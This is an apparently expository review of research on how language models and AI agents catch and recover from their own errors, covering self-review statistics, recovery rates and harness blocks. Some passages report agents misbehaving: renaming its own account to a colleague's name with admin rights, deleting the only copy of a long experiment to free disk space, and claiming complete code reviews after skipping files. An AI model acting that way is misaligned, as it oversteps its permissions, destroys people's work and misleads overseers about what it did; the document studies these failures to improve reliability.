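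Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer gets easier as the number of acceptable answers grows, while a checker may still have to judge borderline cases. Most people can write a grammatical sentence in their own language but may struggle to say whether an unusual one is grammatical.

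This advantage is small for factual questions, because confirming a fact usually takes the same knowledge as recalling it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine kinds of task and found that checking helped more with logic puzzles and mathematics than with questions that depend on knowledge. *The Future of Facts* (2026) does find an advantage for checking facts, but only for those whose frequency in a model's training data falls within a certain range. Perhaps a model can recognise such facts before it can reliably recall them.

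In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) directly tested how the ease of checking an answer affects self-correction by having models review their answers to several kinds of problem. One kind was satisfiability, which involves finding true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true. Finding the values is hard, but anyone can check them by putting them into the formula. On these problems, review removed about 66 per cent of the errors, averaged across the models, and no model changed more than 2.1 per cent of its answers from right to wrong.

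On harder reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, models changed up to 13.25 per cent of all their answers from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how checkable each of about 23 types of reasoning puzzle in one benchmark was. The more checkable a type was, the more review tended to help (a rank correlation of 0.65).

Models can also detect some of their errors in difficult mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged each step of their own solutions, and the share of steps on which they agreed with human annotators was higher than the share of steps that were correct. A model that approved every step would agree with the annotators only on the correct ones. To agree more often than that, it must reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

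### Errors that a second attempt does not repeat

Some wrong answers come from chance, as when a model samples an improbable token early in a calculation. The third premise does not apply to these errors because the model's knowledge did not cause them, so a second attempt may well succeed.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues helps to estimate how common errors that vary between attempts are. When GPT-3.5 answered a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, a single answer was right 76.7 per cent of the time. Taking the most common of three answers raised this to 82.5 per cent, and the most common of nine to 88.2 per cent. The model had the same knowledge on every attempt, so the improvement came from cancelling out the errors that varied.

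Voting would have helped more if all the errors had been due to chance. If every attempt at every problem had the same independent 76.7 per cent chance of being right, at least five of nine attempts would be right about 96 per cent of the time. The actual figure was about eight points lower, which suggests that GPT-3.5 got some problems wrong on most attempts, as the argument from shared knowledge predicts.

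Voting differs somewhat from review because it uses several independent attempts. A reviewer who solves the problem once more and gets a different answer knows that at least one of the two is wrong, but not which. To choose between them, the reviewer needs another attempt or a reason to prefer one answer. At a temperature of zero, repeating the same prompt normally gives the same answer, so a model can gain from a second pass only if something in the prompt changes.

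### The experiments of 2023

By the end of 2023, several groups had reported that language models improved when asked to review their answers. Huang and colleagues found that two of the best-known results relied on access to the correct answers. Software checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the review as soon as they matched, so the model could fix wrong answers but had no chance to change right ones. With this check, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent.

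Huang's group then removed the help and had each model answer a question, review its answer for problems and answer again. GPT-3.5's accuracy now fell slightly, to 75.1 per cent. GPT-4's fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after two. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 questions, so the first fall amounts to eight answers. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent, perhaps because the request for a review pushed it towards choosing another option.

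The wording of the request mattered. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, lost 3.5 points on GSM8K when told to report any serious problems, but only half a point when told to verify its answer and explain. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that models can correct themselves if the prompt is unbiased and the temperature is zero. It tested four models and reported no margins of error.

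Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues studied finding errors separately from fixing them (*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, 2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and recorded the first wrong step, if any, in each. People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the errors were. GPT-4, the best model tested, identified that first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.87 per cent of the time.

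Fixing errors went better. When told which step was wrong and asked to continue from there, PaLM 2 repaired between 18 and 44 per cent of its wrong answers, depending on the task. Some of this was luck, since redoing a randomly chosen step repaired between 5 and 22 per cent.

Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding errors was the main obstacle. Knowledge shared between the model that made the errors and the model checking for them cannot fully explain this difficulty, because GPT-4 was looking for another model's errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models also struggled to find errors in students' solutions, even when they had a correct solution to compare them with. These models seem to have been poor at checking, which training might improve.

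### Models that check themselves before answering

Reasoning models released since then often check their work without being asked. Lu and colleagues searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These phrases appeared in 96 per cent of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73 per cent from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1 to 2 per cent from two families with less training in reasoning.

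An additional review barely helped the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, possibly because they had already made the corrections they could. But reasoning training also made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers, and models were more likely to accept any wrong answer that resembled their own. Lu and colleagues compare this to people's tendency to trust solutions that resemble their own reasoning.

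The phrases show that a model is checking, but not that the checks find anything. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 mathematics solutions from each of eight reasoning models. They had another model mark every point where the reasoning reached a possible final answer, then compared each answer with the next one.

More than 90 per cent of the reasoning between consecutive answers left the answer unchanged. For most models, less than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reasoning after the first answer made up 17 to 48 per cent of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

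The 2 per cent figure understates how well the models caught errors, because a check on a right answer has nothing to correct. If a model's first answer is right 80 per cent of the time and checking raises this to 82, checking has achieved a tenth of the possible improvement, which is still not much. The figures also leave out any errors that the model corrected before it first reached an answer. But *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) looks at checks during the reasoning and also finds that most of them only confirm what the model already had.

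Training on examples of self-checking can still improve a model, mainly by making its first answers better. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on solutions that either stopped at the first answer or continued to the sixth. Training on the longer solutions raised final accuracy by about 4 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections.

These results are compatible with Tsui's finding that reasoning models usually recover from an error inserted in their own text, because a model is more likely to accept an error it made itself than one that was inserted.

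Training models specifically to assess their own work has done better. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) were developing a model to write mathematical proofs and noticed that it tended to mark its own proofs correct even when a separately trained checker easily found flaws. They changed the reward so that 76 per cent depended on the proof and 24 per cent on the model's assessment of it.

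Under this scheme, a worthless proof scores 0 if the model calls it perfect, but can score 0.24 out of 1 if the model describes its flaws accurately. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. The model therefore does best by fixing the flaws it finds, and next best by reporting them.

After this training, the model's proofs improved substantially when it reviewed and rewrote them over several rounds. When it didn't fully solve a competition problem, it could usually identify the real flaws in its proof. The model had no outside information during these reviews, but its training relied on a checker that had learned from proofs scored by experts. Proofs are also unusually well suited to review because every step is written down. Even so, Shao and colleagues provide good evidence that a model can learn to recognise flaws in work it has just produced.

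### When a review does more good than harm

A reviewer can also introduce errors into correct work. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and the reviewer finds half of the 20 wrong ones and corrects 60 per cent of those, which adds 6 right answers. If they also change 5 per cent of the 80 right answers to wrong ones, they lose 4 and end with 82. If they change 10 per cent, they lose 8 and end with 78.

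More generally, let *A* be the share of answers that are right at first, *d* the share of wrong answers the reviewer finds, *r* the share of those they repair, and *h* the share of right answers they spoil. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × d × r − A × h

The review breaks even when *h* equals (1 − A) × d × r / A. In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.8, or 7.5 per cent.

The better the first answers are, the smaller the share of right answers a reviewer can spoil before the review lowers accuracy. If the reviewer repairs 30 per cent of wrong answers, this break-even point is 30 per cent when half of the first answers are right, 3.3 per cent when 90 per cent are right, and 0.3 per cent when 99 per cent are right. A review that helps a weak worker can therefore harm a strong one. Tyen and colleagues describe a procedure that would raise accuracy on one task from 50 to 68.6 per cent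 but lower it from 99 to 92.8 per cent.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) studies 29 open models on three tests, using an equivalent formula that combines finding and repairing errors into one recovery rate. Self-review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. Zhang warns that the surviving records are incomplete and that only some of the results could be checked against individual answers.

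The table applies the formula to some of Zhang's results and some from Stav and colleagues.

| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Break-even point for spoiling | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school mathematics (Zhang) | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 12.4% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, questions about a passage (Zhang) | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 4.2% | −1.1 |
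| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability (Stav) | 75.6% | 73% | 0% | 23.7% | +17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning (Stav) | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.4% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, open-ended reasoning (Stav) | 80.9% | 9.4% | 0.5% | 2.2% | +1.4 |

Llama corrected over a third of its wrong answers but still lost accuracy, because it started with many right answers and changed more of them to wrong ones than it corrected. Gemini, the strongest model in the table, corrected few of its wrong answers but left nearly all of its right ones unchanged. Claude Haiku's results varied greatly with the task.

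A reviewer that is reluctant to change anything can avoid doing harm, but it may also achieve nothing. Zhang reports that OLMo-3-7B reviewed 1,319 mathematics answers under a rule favouring the original, and had 533 right answers before the review and the same 533 afterwards. Pushing models to change their answers did not help either. Zhang tried five wordings of the request on 11 models with the passage questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. When the request to switch answers was more forceful, models spoiled more right answers than they corrected wrong ones.

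A more promising approach is to review only the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose the worker in the example is unsure about 30 of the 100 answers, and half of those are wrong. Even the careless reviewer who spoils 10 per cent of right answers would then, on average, correct 4.5 wrong answers and spoil 1.5 right ones. That leaves 83 right answers, compared with 78 when the same reviewer checks all 100.

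Selective review depends on the worker doubting the answers that are wrong. Zhang trained classifiers to decide whether to request a review, based on the first answer and signs of the model's confidence in it. For Qwen2.5-7B on the passage questions, reviewing every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent, while selective review raised it to 86.0. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on the questions about cause, reviewing every answer raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent, but selective review left it at 56.1.

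## Catching an error from its results

The result of a tool call gives an agent information that it could not get by rereading its own work. If the agent in the coffee example orders 40 kilograms and the supplier's confirmation includes the quantity, the agent has another chance to notice the error. In Sellen's diary study, people caught a little over half of their slips and mistakes from the results.

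Sellen gives four conditions for catching an error from its results: the person has an expectation about the result, the action has a perceptible effect, the person pays attention to that effect, and they connect the surprise with their own action. Blavier and colleagues add that the expectation depends on the person's goal, which can be precise or very vague. Someone who knows the task well usually has a more precise goal.

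### An agent that waited 81 turns for a reply

Wang and colleagues describe a run in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It used its administrator rights in the chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for Alex. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

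The agent did expect Alex to answer, but it apparently set no deadline, so the silence never contradicted that expectation. If the agent had written "Alex should reply within five turns", a sixth turn without a reply would have been a surprise.

According to Wang and colleagues, two observations showed effects of the error. The missing reply was a weaker sign, because turns without a reply look much alike.

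A person can fail to look at the screen, but the harness puts every observation into the agent's context. The model can still generate its next step without using that observation. The agent also sees only the results of the calls it makes. It could have opened the message it had sent and checked the recipient, but it had no particular reason to do so while it waited.

The agent also needed to connect the silence with its own actions. A colleague may be slow to reply for many reasons, and in its reports the agent treated the delay as something to wait out. The staff in Barker's hospital study similarly mistook the complications of medication errors for signs of the illness.

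We can't tell from the trace whether the model ignored the evidence or considered it and judged it irrelevant. We could ask a person which it was, but for the agent we know only that it never mentioned an error or changed course.

Blavier and colleagues report that people who are unsure whether they have done something tend to check the result instead of searching their memory. For example, they taste the coffee to find out whether they put sugar in it. An agent has a better record of its actions than a person, because its context contains every call it made, at least until compaction. But that record shows what the agent tried to do, so the agent may still need to check the result to find out what happened. In this case, the record alone would have been enough, because it contained both the renaming and the wrong recipient.

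Even after noticing the error, the agent would have had to change the name back in the company's chat system, where the new one was stored.

### Results that look normal

A result can reveal an error only if it differs from what a correct action would have produced. Obada Kraishan set up tools to return faulty results in an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite. Agents flagged the fault in 91 per cent of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59 per cent when it returned a wrong but plausible value. The faults were in the tools, but an agent that makes its own error often gets a plausible result too, such as a normal price list from a search for the wrong supplier.

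Omissions are even harder to notice from results, because a skipped step may leave no trace in them. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Nolan Smyth and colleagues in which, in 68 per cent of runs, coding agents skipped some of the files they had to review. In 80 per cent of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. The finished review contained comments on the files the agent had read, but no sign of the others.

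An agent can also get the result it wanted and still have done serious damage. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The deletion freed enough space to finish the build, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

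The agent had an expectation only about the free space, and the result matched it. A more careful agent would also have expected certain things to stay the same. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs they audited, none of them necessary for the task. The agents took 97 per cent of them without acknowledging any risk, and 75 per cent were irreversible. An agent that notices an irreversible error from its results, even immediately, is too late to undo it.

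Sometimes an action succeeds but the agent never sees the result. Suppose the coffee supplier accepts an order, but the confirmation gets lost on the way back. An agent that expects a confirmation will notice that something is wrong and may order again, so eight kilograms arrive instead of four. That agent has met most of Sellen's conditions and still drawn the wrong conclusion. In UndoBench, a test of recovery that Wang and colleagues cite, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53 per cent of trials. The agent should check whether the first order went through before placing another.

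### How often and how quickly agents recover

To measure recovery, Duan and colleagues recorded when each of the 1,403 errors in their collection of agent runs began, when the agent visibly recognised it, and when its effect was gone. They counted an agent as recognising an error if it acknowledged the error or took action specifically to correct it. Recovery meant resolving that one error, whether or not the agent finished the task.

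In desktop tasks, such as editing documents and spreadsheets, the agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors, or 54.8 per cent. In web tasks they recovered from 66 of 201, or 32.8 per cent. This difference does not establish that websites give poorer feedback than desktop programs, because the web runs all came from one agent using GPT-5, while the desktop runs came from agents using three other models. The web records also had no screenshots, so the annotators had less evidence that an error had gone away.

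Agents usually recognised an error about one step after making it. The median time from error to recovery was two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, though the slowest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps respectively. We would expect recognition within a step if agents noticed errors in the next observation, but they could also have noticed by rereading the action itself. Duan and colleagues did not separate the two routes.

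The one-step figure covers only errors that the agent visibly recognised and recovered from, so it leaves out errors that the agent recognised too late to fix or never recognised. It shows that agents tend to be quick when they do succeed, but it is not evidence that they recognise most errors within a step.

In 172 of the 725 recoveries, or 24 per cent, the annotators could not identify a point where the agent recognised its error. Duan and colleagues describe a shopping agent that has already found that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement, but keeps switching between the two pages. It eventually picks the right product without ever remarking on the loop.

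Some of these agents may have recognised the error without writing anything about it. Others may have recovered just by continuing with the task, which psychologists would not count as detection. The recovery rate therefore differs from the detection rate, because it includes errors that went away without agents noticing them and leaves out errors that agents noticed but could not fix.

In the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6 per cent of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9 per cent. The two Claude models were still about 20 points apart on tasks where all three models made errors, so easier tasks alone do not explain the newer model's higher rate.

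Partial recovery hardly helped agents finish. They completed 60.0 per cent of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0 per cent of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6 per cent of those in which they recovered from none. The first figure is probably high partly because agents are more likely both to fix their errors and to finish when a task is easy. But the other two figures suggest that one uncorrected error is often enough to make an agent fail.

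### Looking for one's usual errors

People also check results for errors they often make, such as writing last year's date in January. If agents did something similar, they should get better at catching errors they had already made.

Duan and colleagues' result for repeated errors appears to support this. They paired each error from which an agent had recovered with every later error in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. Agents recovered from 76.0 per cent of later errors of the same type and 47.5 per cent of those of a different type. Where they recovered from both errors, the later recovery took no longer than the earlier one in 79.4 per cent of same-type pairs and 52.5 per cent of the others. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent reuses the feedback and corrective actions from the first time.

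Differences in difficulty could produce the same pattern without any learning. Suppose half of all error types are easy, and agents recover from them 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are hard, and agents recover 10 per cent of the time. If an agent has recovered from an error, there is a 90 per cent chance that its type is easy. The chance that the agent recovers from the next error of that type is then

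0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent

The chance is still 50 per cent for a later error of an unrelated type. These invented rates give a larger gap than Duan and colleagues observed.

The pairing method may widen the gap further. A run with two recovered errors of the same type contributes one pair, but a run with five contributes ten. An agent that kept typing into the wrong field and fixing it would therefore count heavily towards the 76.0 per cent. It would be a poor example of learning from experience, since it had not learned to find the right field.

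Researchers could test the explanation from experience by deleting the earlier error and its correction from the context, then checking whether the agent still recovers as often from the later error. Akshit Sinha and colleagues, whom Wang and colleagues cite, did something close to the reverse. They inserted wrong outputs into a model's history, and its accuracy at later steps fell. So an earlier error in the context can make further errors more likely, whether or not it helps the agent recover.

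A person keeps the January habit from year to year. Even if an agent learns within a run, its next run starts without any record of the error unless the harness saves one. Duan and colleagues cite evidence that saved reflections on failed attempts can improve later ones, but also that stored experiences can pass old errors on. The closest equivalent to the human habit may be a line in the developer's instructions that lists the agent's usual errors, though the developer, rather than the agent, noticed them.

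### Noticing with and without an error message

Rahman and colleagues analysed 2,518 agent runs: 1,851 on tasks in a computer terminal, 565 on repairing software and 102 on analysing biological data. Two people independently marked the agent's first mistake of any kind, including slips, in each run. The researchers then used two language models to check whether the agent ever acknowledged going wrong in the reasoning that followed.

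In 38.5 per cent of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent never noticed its first one. When agents did notice, it was usually because the environment had returned an error message. They caught the mistake without any visible sign of trouble in only about one run in seven. If both figures cover the same runs, error messages prompted roughly three quarters of the detections.

Rahman and colleagues counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, so an agent could have caught any of these mistakes by rereading, without waiting for a result. The one run in seven includes any runs where the agent caught its mistake that way, and any where it noticed that an ordinary-looking result did not fit. Agents therefore seem to be weak at outcome-based detection when they have to supply the expectation themselves.

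In the software tasks, the agents overlooked the mistake when reasoning in 76 per cent of cases, but still solved 72 per cent of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the feedback that programs give, since tests expose the error and confirm the repair. This also suggests that an agent can sometimes recover without meeting Sellen's last condition. It has to fix a failing test whoever caused the failure, so it does not need to connect the failure with its own action.

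In the terminal tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19 per cent of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to poorer feedback. That may be part of the reason, but a terminal also returns an error message for many failed commands, and mistakes in the terminal tasks may have been harder to fix. The researchers compared different tasks instead of varying the feedback on the same task, so they cannot tell the two explanations apart.

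In 84.1 per cent of failed software and terminal runs, the final step looked correct on its own, so an agent that checks only its latest result would usually find nothing wrong. This fits the finding in *Failure as a Process* that signs of an error tend to appear only after the agent can no longer recover.

### What a higher recovery rate is worth

Errors also lead to further errors. Rahman and colleagues found that in the software tasks, 40.4 per cent of steps after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0 per cent of steps after a correct one. In the terminal tasks, the figures were 58.1 and 5.3 per cent. Part of the difference is because some tasks are harder throughout, but many of the later errors resulted from an earlier one.

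Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much recovery matters under these conditions. A run can be clean, affected by an error, or lost beyond repair. At each step, a clean run has a 3 per cent chance of becoming affected, and an affected run has a 5 per cent chance of being lost. Let *r* be the chance that an agent in an affected run notices the error and recovers at a given step. Then

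clean at next step = 0.97 × clean now + r × affected now

affected at next step = 0.03 × clean now + (0.95 − r) × affected now

Starting from a clean run, these equations give the following results after 100 steps.

| Chance of recovery at each step (r) | Clean | Affected | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| 5% | 23% | 8% | 69% |
| 25% | 58% | 6% | 36% |

The probabilities are illustrative, but they show that an agent can finish far more often if it catches its errors promptly, even if it makes them at the same rate. In the model, the chance of recovery stays the same however long an error has been there. This is probably optimistic, because an agent has more to undo after building ten steps on a false belief than after building one.

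### Evidence that no agent acted on

Wang and colleagues' analysis of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems is much less encouraging about how agents use results. In 68 of the runs (72 per cent), the trace contained evidence of the error before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88 per cent), an agent had the evidence available but did not act on it. In 41 of those 60, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on unchanged.

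In the 41 runs, the agents may have failed to notice the evidence, or they may have had it without connecting it to their own belief. In the other 19, the agent had at least noticed the evidence, so it failed at a later step.

In 32 of the 68 runs, this evidence was already in the trace when the agent made the error, so the agent could have found it by rereading. In the other 36, the evidence first appeared afterwards, and only these runs are clear examples of agents failing to use new information.

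Wang and colleagues also recorded who, if anyone, flagged that something had gone wrong. Someone or something did so in 29 runs.

| Who flagged the problem | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent that made the error, or the orchestrator directing it | 17 |
| A tool or verifier | 9 |
| Another agent | 3 |

An *orchestrator* is an agent that assigns work to the others and follows their progress. Grouping it with the agent that made the error makes self-detection look more common than it was. In one system, many of the flags came from a progress record that the orchestrator kept, which was designed to spot loops. In another 14 runs, an agent expressed doubt, for example by asking someone to verify a claim, but nobody followed up.

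The agents responded in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan. None of the responses removed all of the error's effects, and only four removed some of them. Typically, the agents had detected the loop but not identified its cause. Their new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so they fell into a slightly different form of the same loop.

Wang and colleagues found no successful responses largely because of how they selected the errors. They looked only at failed runs and, in each, traced the earliest error that led to the failure. An error that the agent had fully corrected could not have caused the failure, so they would not have traced it. They did come across such corrections. In 11 runs, they placed the origin of the failure later than earlier human annotators had, and in most of these the annotators had picked a real error that the agent went on to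 repair.

The same selection affects the 88 per cent, though less completely. Agents that act on contrary evidence are more likely to succeed, so failed runs include too few of them. The 72 per cent is more informative, because it shows that many failures happened even though contrary evidence was available. Hindsight may have inflated this figure, because an annotator who reads the whole trace and knows that the run failed can recognise contrary evidence more easily than an agent in the middle of the work.

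Some agents also had no chance to use their evidence. In about 16 of the 95 runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a request, which stopped the orchestrator. The harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written.

### Why the recovery rates differ

| Study | Runs examined | What counted as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 1,259, successful and failed | The agent resolved the individual error | 52% of errors |
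| Rahman and colleagues | 2,518, successful and failed | The agent solved the task despite its first mistake | 30.5% of runs with a first mistake |
| Wang and colleagues | 95, all failed | A response removed all effects of the error | 0 of 34 runs with a response |

These rates are compatible, because the choice of which runs to study could by itself explain the difference between the first and the last. Suppose agents make one error in each of 100 runs and correct 52 of them. If the corrected runs all succeed and the other 48 all fail, a researcher who studies every run finds a recovery rate of 52 per cent, while one who studies only the failed runs finds 48 errors and no recoveries.

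The annotation methods differ too. Duan and colleagues had two language models label each run independently, and three researchers then checked every label. Wang and colleagues used labels from a single model, though each label points to a specific place in the trace. Their question was also harder, because deciding whether an observation contradicted an agent's belief requires working out what the belief was, while it is fairly easy to see whether a page now shows the right field.

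The failed runs come from older models, in collections published in 2025, and Duan and colleagues' newest models are also no longer the strongest. The 20-point gap between the two Claude models suggests that later models recover more often, at least in desktop tasks. But more capable agents also take on longer tasks, in which a result may arrive long after the action that caused it. It is therefore uncertain whether agents now catch a larger share of their errors in practice.

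Duan and colleagues' 52 per cent is the best of the three figures for estimating how often agents recover from an error, because it is based on individual errors in both successful and failed runs. Wang and colleagues' analysis is more useful for explaining what goes wrong when agents don't recover.

### False beliefs in unfamiliar games

Players of the ARC-AGI-3 games can learn the rules only from the results of their actions, so the games can be used to compare how people and agents catch errors this way. In the runs that Liu and colleagues examined, people corrected 11 of 15 false conclusions about the rules and agents corrected 451 of 593, about three quarters in each case.

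One participant believed that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change. Later they clicked the shape's white endpoint, saw the shape change length where it was, and took back that explanation. All four of Sellen's conditions held. The participant expected no change, the change was visible, they were watching, and it followed directly from their click. Most results in these games are like this, so the games are easier to learn from than a chat in which a colleague doesn't reply.

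The near-equal rates are weak evidence that people and agents are equally good at this. People drew only 15 false conclusions, so their true rate could be anywhere from about 45 to 92 per cent. They also had far fewer errors to correct, about one per ten runs, compared with five per run for agents. People more often said that they did not understand a rule, 79 times compared with 29 for agents, instead of settling on a wrong one. Half of the human runs also contained rough descriptions of a rule that left out details, compared with 14 per cent of the agents' runs. A rough belief gives a vaguer expectation, so fewer results contradict it and researchers count fewer errors.

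Counting only successful runs also limits the comparison. Participants who gave up on a game or reached the one-hour limit left the study. For the agents, Liu and colleagues counted 119 successful runs and excluded six failed runs by the same systems, as well as all runs by agents with simpler harnesses. GPT-6 Astra completed 12 of the 25 games with a simple harness that let it carry notes forward, and all 25 with one that preserved more of its reasoning.

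Agents can also abandon correct beliefs. With the simple harness, GPT-6 Astra later lost or changed 55 of the 221 rules it had correctly recognised, compared with 4 of 132 with the other harness. The counts are only roughly comparable because they depend on what each system wrote down. But they suggest that an agent needs a reliable record of what it learned from earlier results, or it may have to rediscover it.

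Two of the systems behind the 119 runs had the agent write its understanding of the game as a program. The program can make a precise prediction of the screen after each move, and software can then compare that prediction with the actual screen, which makes any mismatch hard to overlook. The agent still has to work out which of its beliefs is wrong, and outside a game it can seldom write a program that predicts everything its actions should change.

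## Being stopped by the environment

A limiting function, or forcing function, stops people whether or not they are paying attention, as a locked door stops someone with the wrong key. The University of New Mexico's online course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* gives an example from cars. In the 1980s, some Audis lurched forwards or backwards when drivers shifted out of park. Drivers now have to press the foot brake before they can shift.

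A locked door is much harder to miss than an unexpected result. But it doesn't show why it won't open, so the person may decide that the lock is stiff and push harder. The lock also stops only people whose key doesn't fit, so a caretaker with a master key can walk into the wrong room.

Most blocks stop an agent less completely than a locked door stops a person. When the harness refuses a tool call, the action has no effect, but the refusal reaches the model as text in the next observation. The model can ignore that text, call another tool, or finish by claiming success, for example that an order went through. The refusal is therefore a limiting function on the action, but noticing the error depends on what the model does with the text. To stop the agent itself, the harness would have to do more, such as rejecting any final reply until the order exists.

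### Six responses to an error

Clayton Lewis and Donald Norman's chapter *Designing for Error* (1986) lists six ways a computer system can respond to a user's error. Reason included the list in *Human Error*, and it has since appeared in teaching material. Stasko's *Handling Errors, Help & Documentation* (2007) gives examples for people using computers. The last column of the table adds possible equivalents for an agent.

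| Response | Example for a person | Possible equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gag: prevent the user from continuing | The computer refuses a wrong login | The harness refuses a call with no quantity in it |
| Warn | An alert box appears | The tool places the order but adds that the amount is unusual |
| Do nothing | A file dragged to an invalid place stays where it was | The tool ignores the call |
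| Self-correct | A spelling checker changes the word | The tool changes "kilo" to "kg" |
| "Let's talk about it" | A debugger opens when a program crashes | The tool asks which of two suppliers the agent means |
| "Teach me" | The system asks what an unknown command should do, then accepts it | The tool asks what "kilo" means and accepts it from then on |

Only gagging is fully a limiting function, although a system that waits for an answer to its question comes close. Johnson's version of the list includes forcing the user to explain.

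Rizzo, Parlangeli and colleagues (1996), in *HCI in Italy*, object that Lewis and Norman's guidelines deal mainly with slips and less with mistakes. A system can block only input it can recognise as illegal, and a wrong plan often consists entirely of legal input.

Even when a system stops people, they often don't understand why. Stasko cites a study of 300 users of a security system, who received 12,117 error messages in 20 months. In 2,517 cases, or 21 per cent, they repeated an error within ten minutes without doing anything correctly in between. Rizzo and colleagues recommend messages that name every object and value involved, because most messages mention only the first item that doesn't fit. They added a button labelled "Since..." to a program that scheduled production at an Italian steel mill, and it listed all the constraints that a rejected command had violated.

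Agents have the same difficulty with terse messages. The agent that created a shared folder in the wrong place had received an accurate message about `sudo` but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### Which errors each block can reveal

The harness or the tool can reject a call that does not fit the declared format. If the coffee agent leaves out the quantity, writes "four" where the format requires a digit, or names a tool that doesn't exist, no order goes through. But "40" fits the format as well as "4" does, so an order for the wrong amount goes through.

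The same weakness can let a typing slip through, because a format check catches a slip only if the result is not another valid command. Norman gives the example of the Soviet satellite Phobos 1, which was on its way to Mars in 1988 when a ground controller left one letter out of a series of commands. The altered code triggered a test sequence intended only for checks on the ground, and the satellite began to tumble and was lost. The magazine *Science* attributed this to bad luck, but Norman suggests that the problem was the design of the command language.

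A compiler, which translates a program into a form the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language. It catches a missing bracket or a misspelt variable name, but not an error that follows those rules, such as charging every customer twice.

*SWE-agent* (2024), by John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues, describes an early programming agent with a similar check built into its editor. The editor rejected any change that introduced a syntax error, so the agent had to try again on an undamaged file. The agent solved more of its test problems with the check than without it. A newer model that seldom writes broken syntax would benefit less.

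A failed test can reveal mistakes as well as slips, because the test's author has specified what the program should do. If four kilograms at £15 per kilogram should cost £60, a test will fail when the program charges £120. However, tests cover only the cases their author thought of, and an agent that writes its own tests may build the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests. A failed test also doesn't block the agent by itself, so the agent can overlook it unless the harness rejects the work until the tests pass.

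A system refuses permission based on what an action would affect, however well the agent wrote the call. This can stop part of a wrong plan, such as deleting another project's files, but it can't stop a wrong action the agent is permitted to take. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" could do so because it was logged in as an administrator.

A required confirmation blocks every action of a certain kind, right or wrong, until someone approves it. Stasko recommends confirmation for destructive commands and a check on implausible amounts, such as "Did you really mean to order 5000?" A question like that might catch the 40 kilograms of coffee, but only if whoever answers it knows the right amount. If the harness sends the question to the agent, the agent is again reviewing its own work without new information. People may answer out of habit. One of Stasko's examples of a slip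 is confirming the deletion of a file instead of cancelling it.

Wang and colleagues estimated which controls would have applied to the errors in their 95 failed runs. In nine of those runs, a tool or verifier had flagged a problem.

| Control | Share of runs in which it would have reached the error |
|---|---|
| Tests | 21% |
| Rules enforced while the agent works | 32% |
| Checking the agent's beliefs against the environment | 43% |
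| A task contract, fixed before the work starts | 67% |

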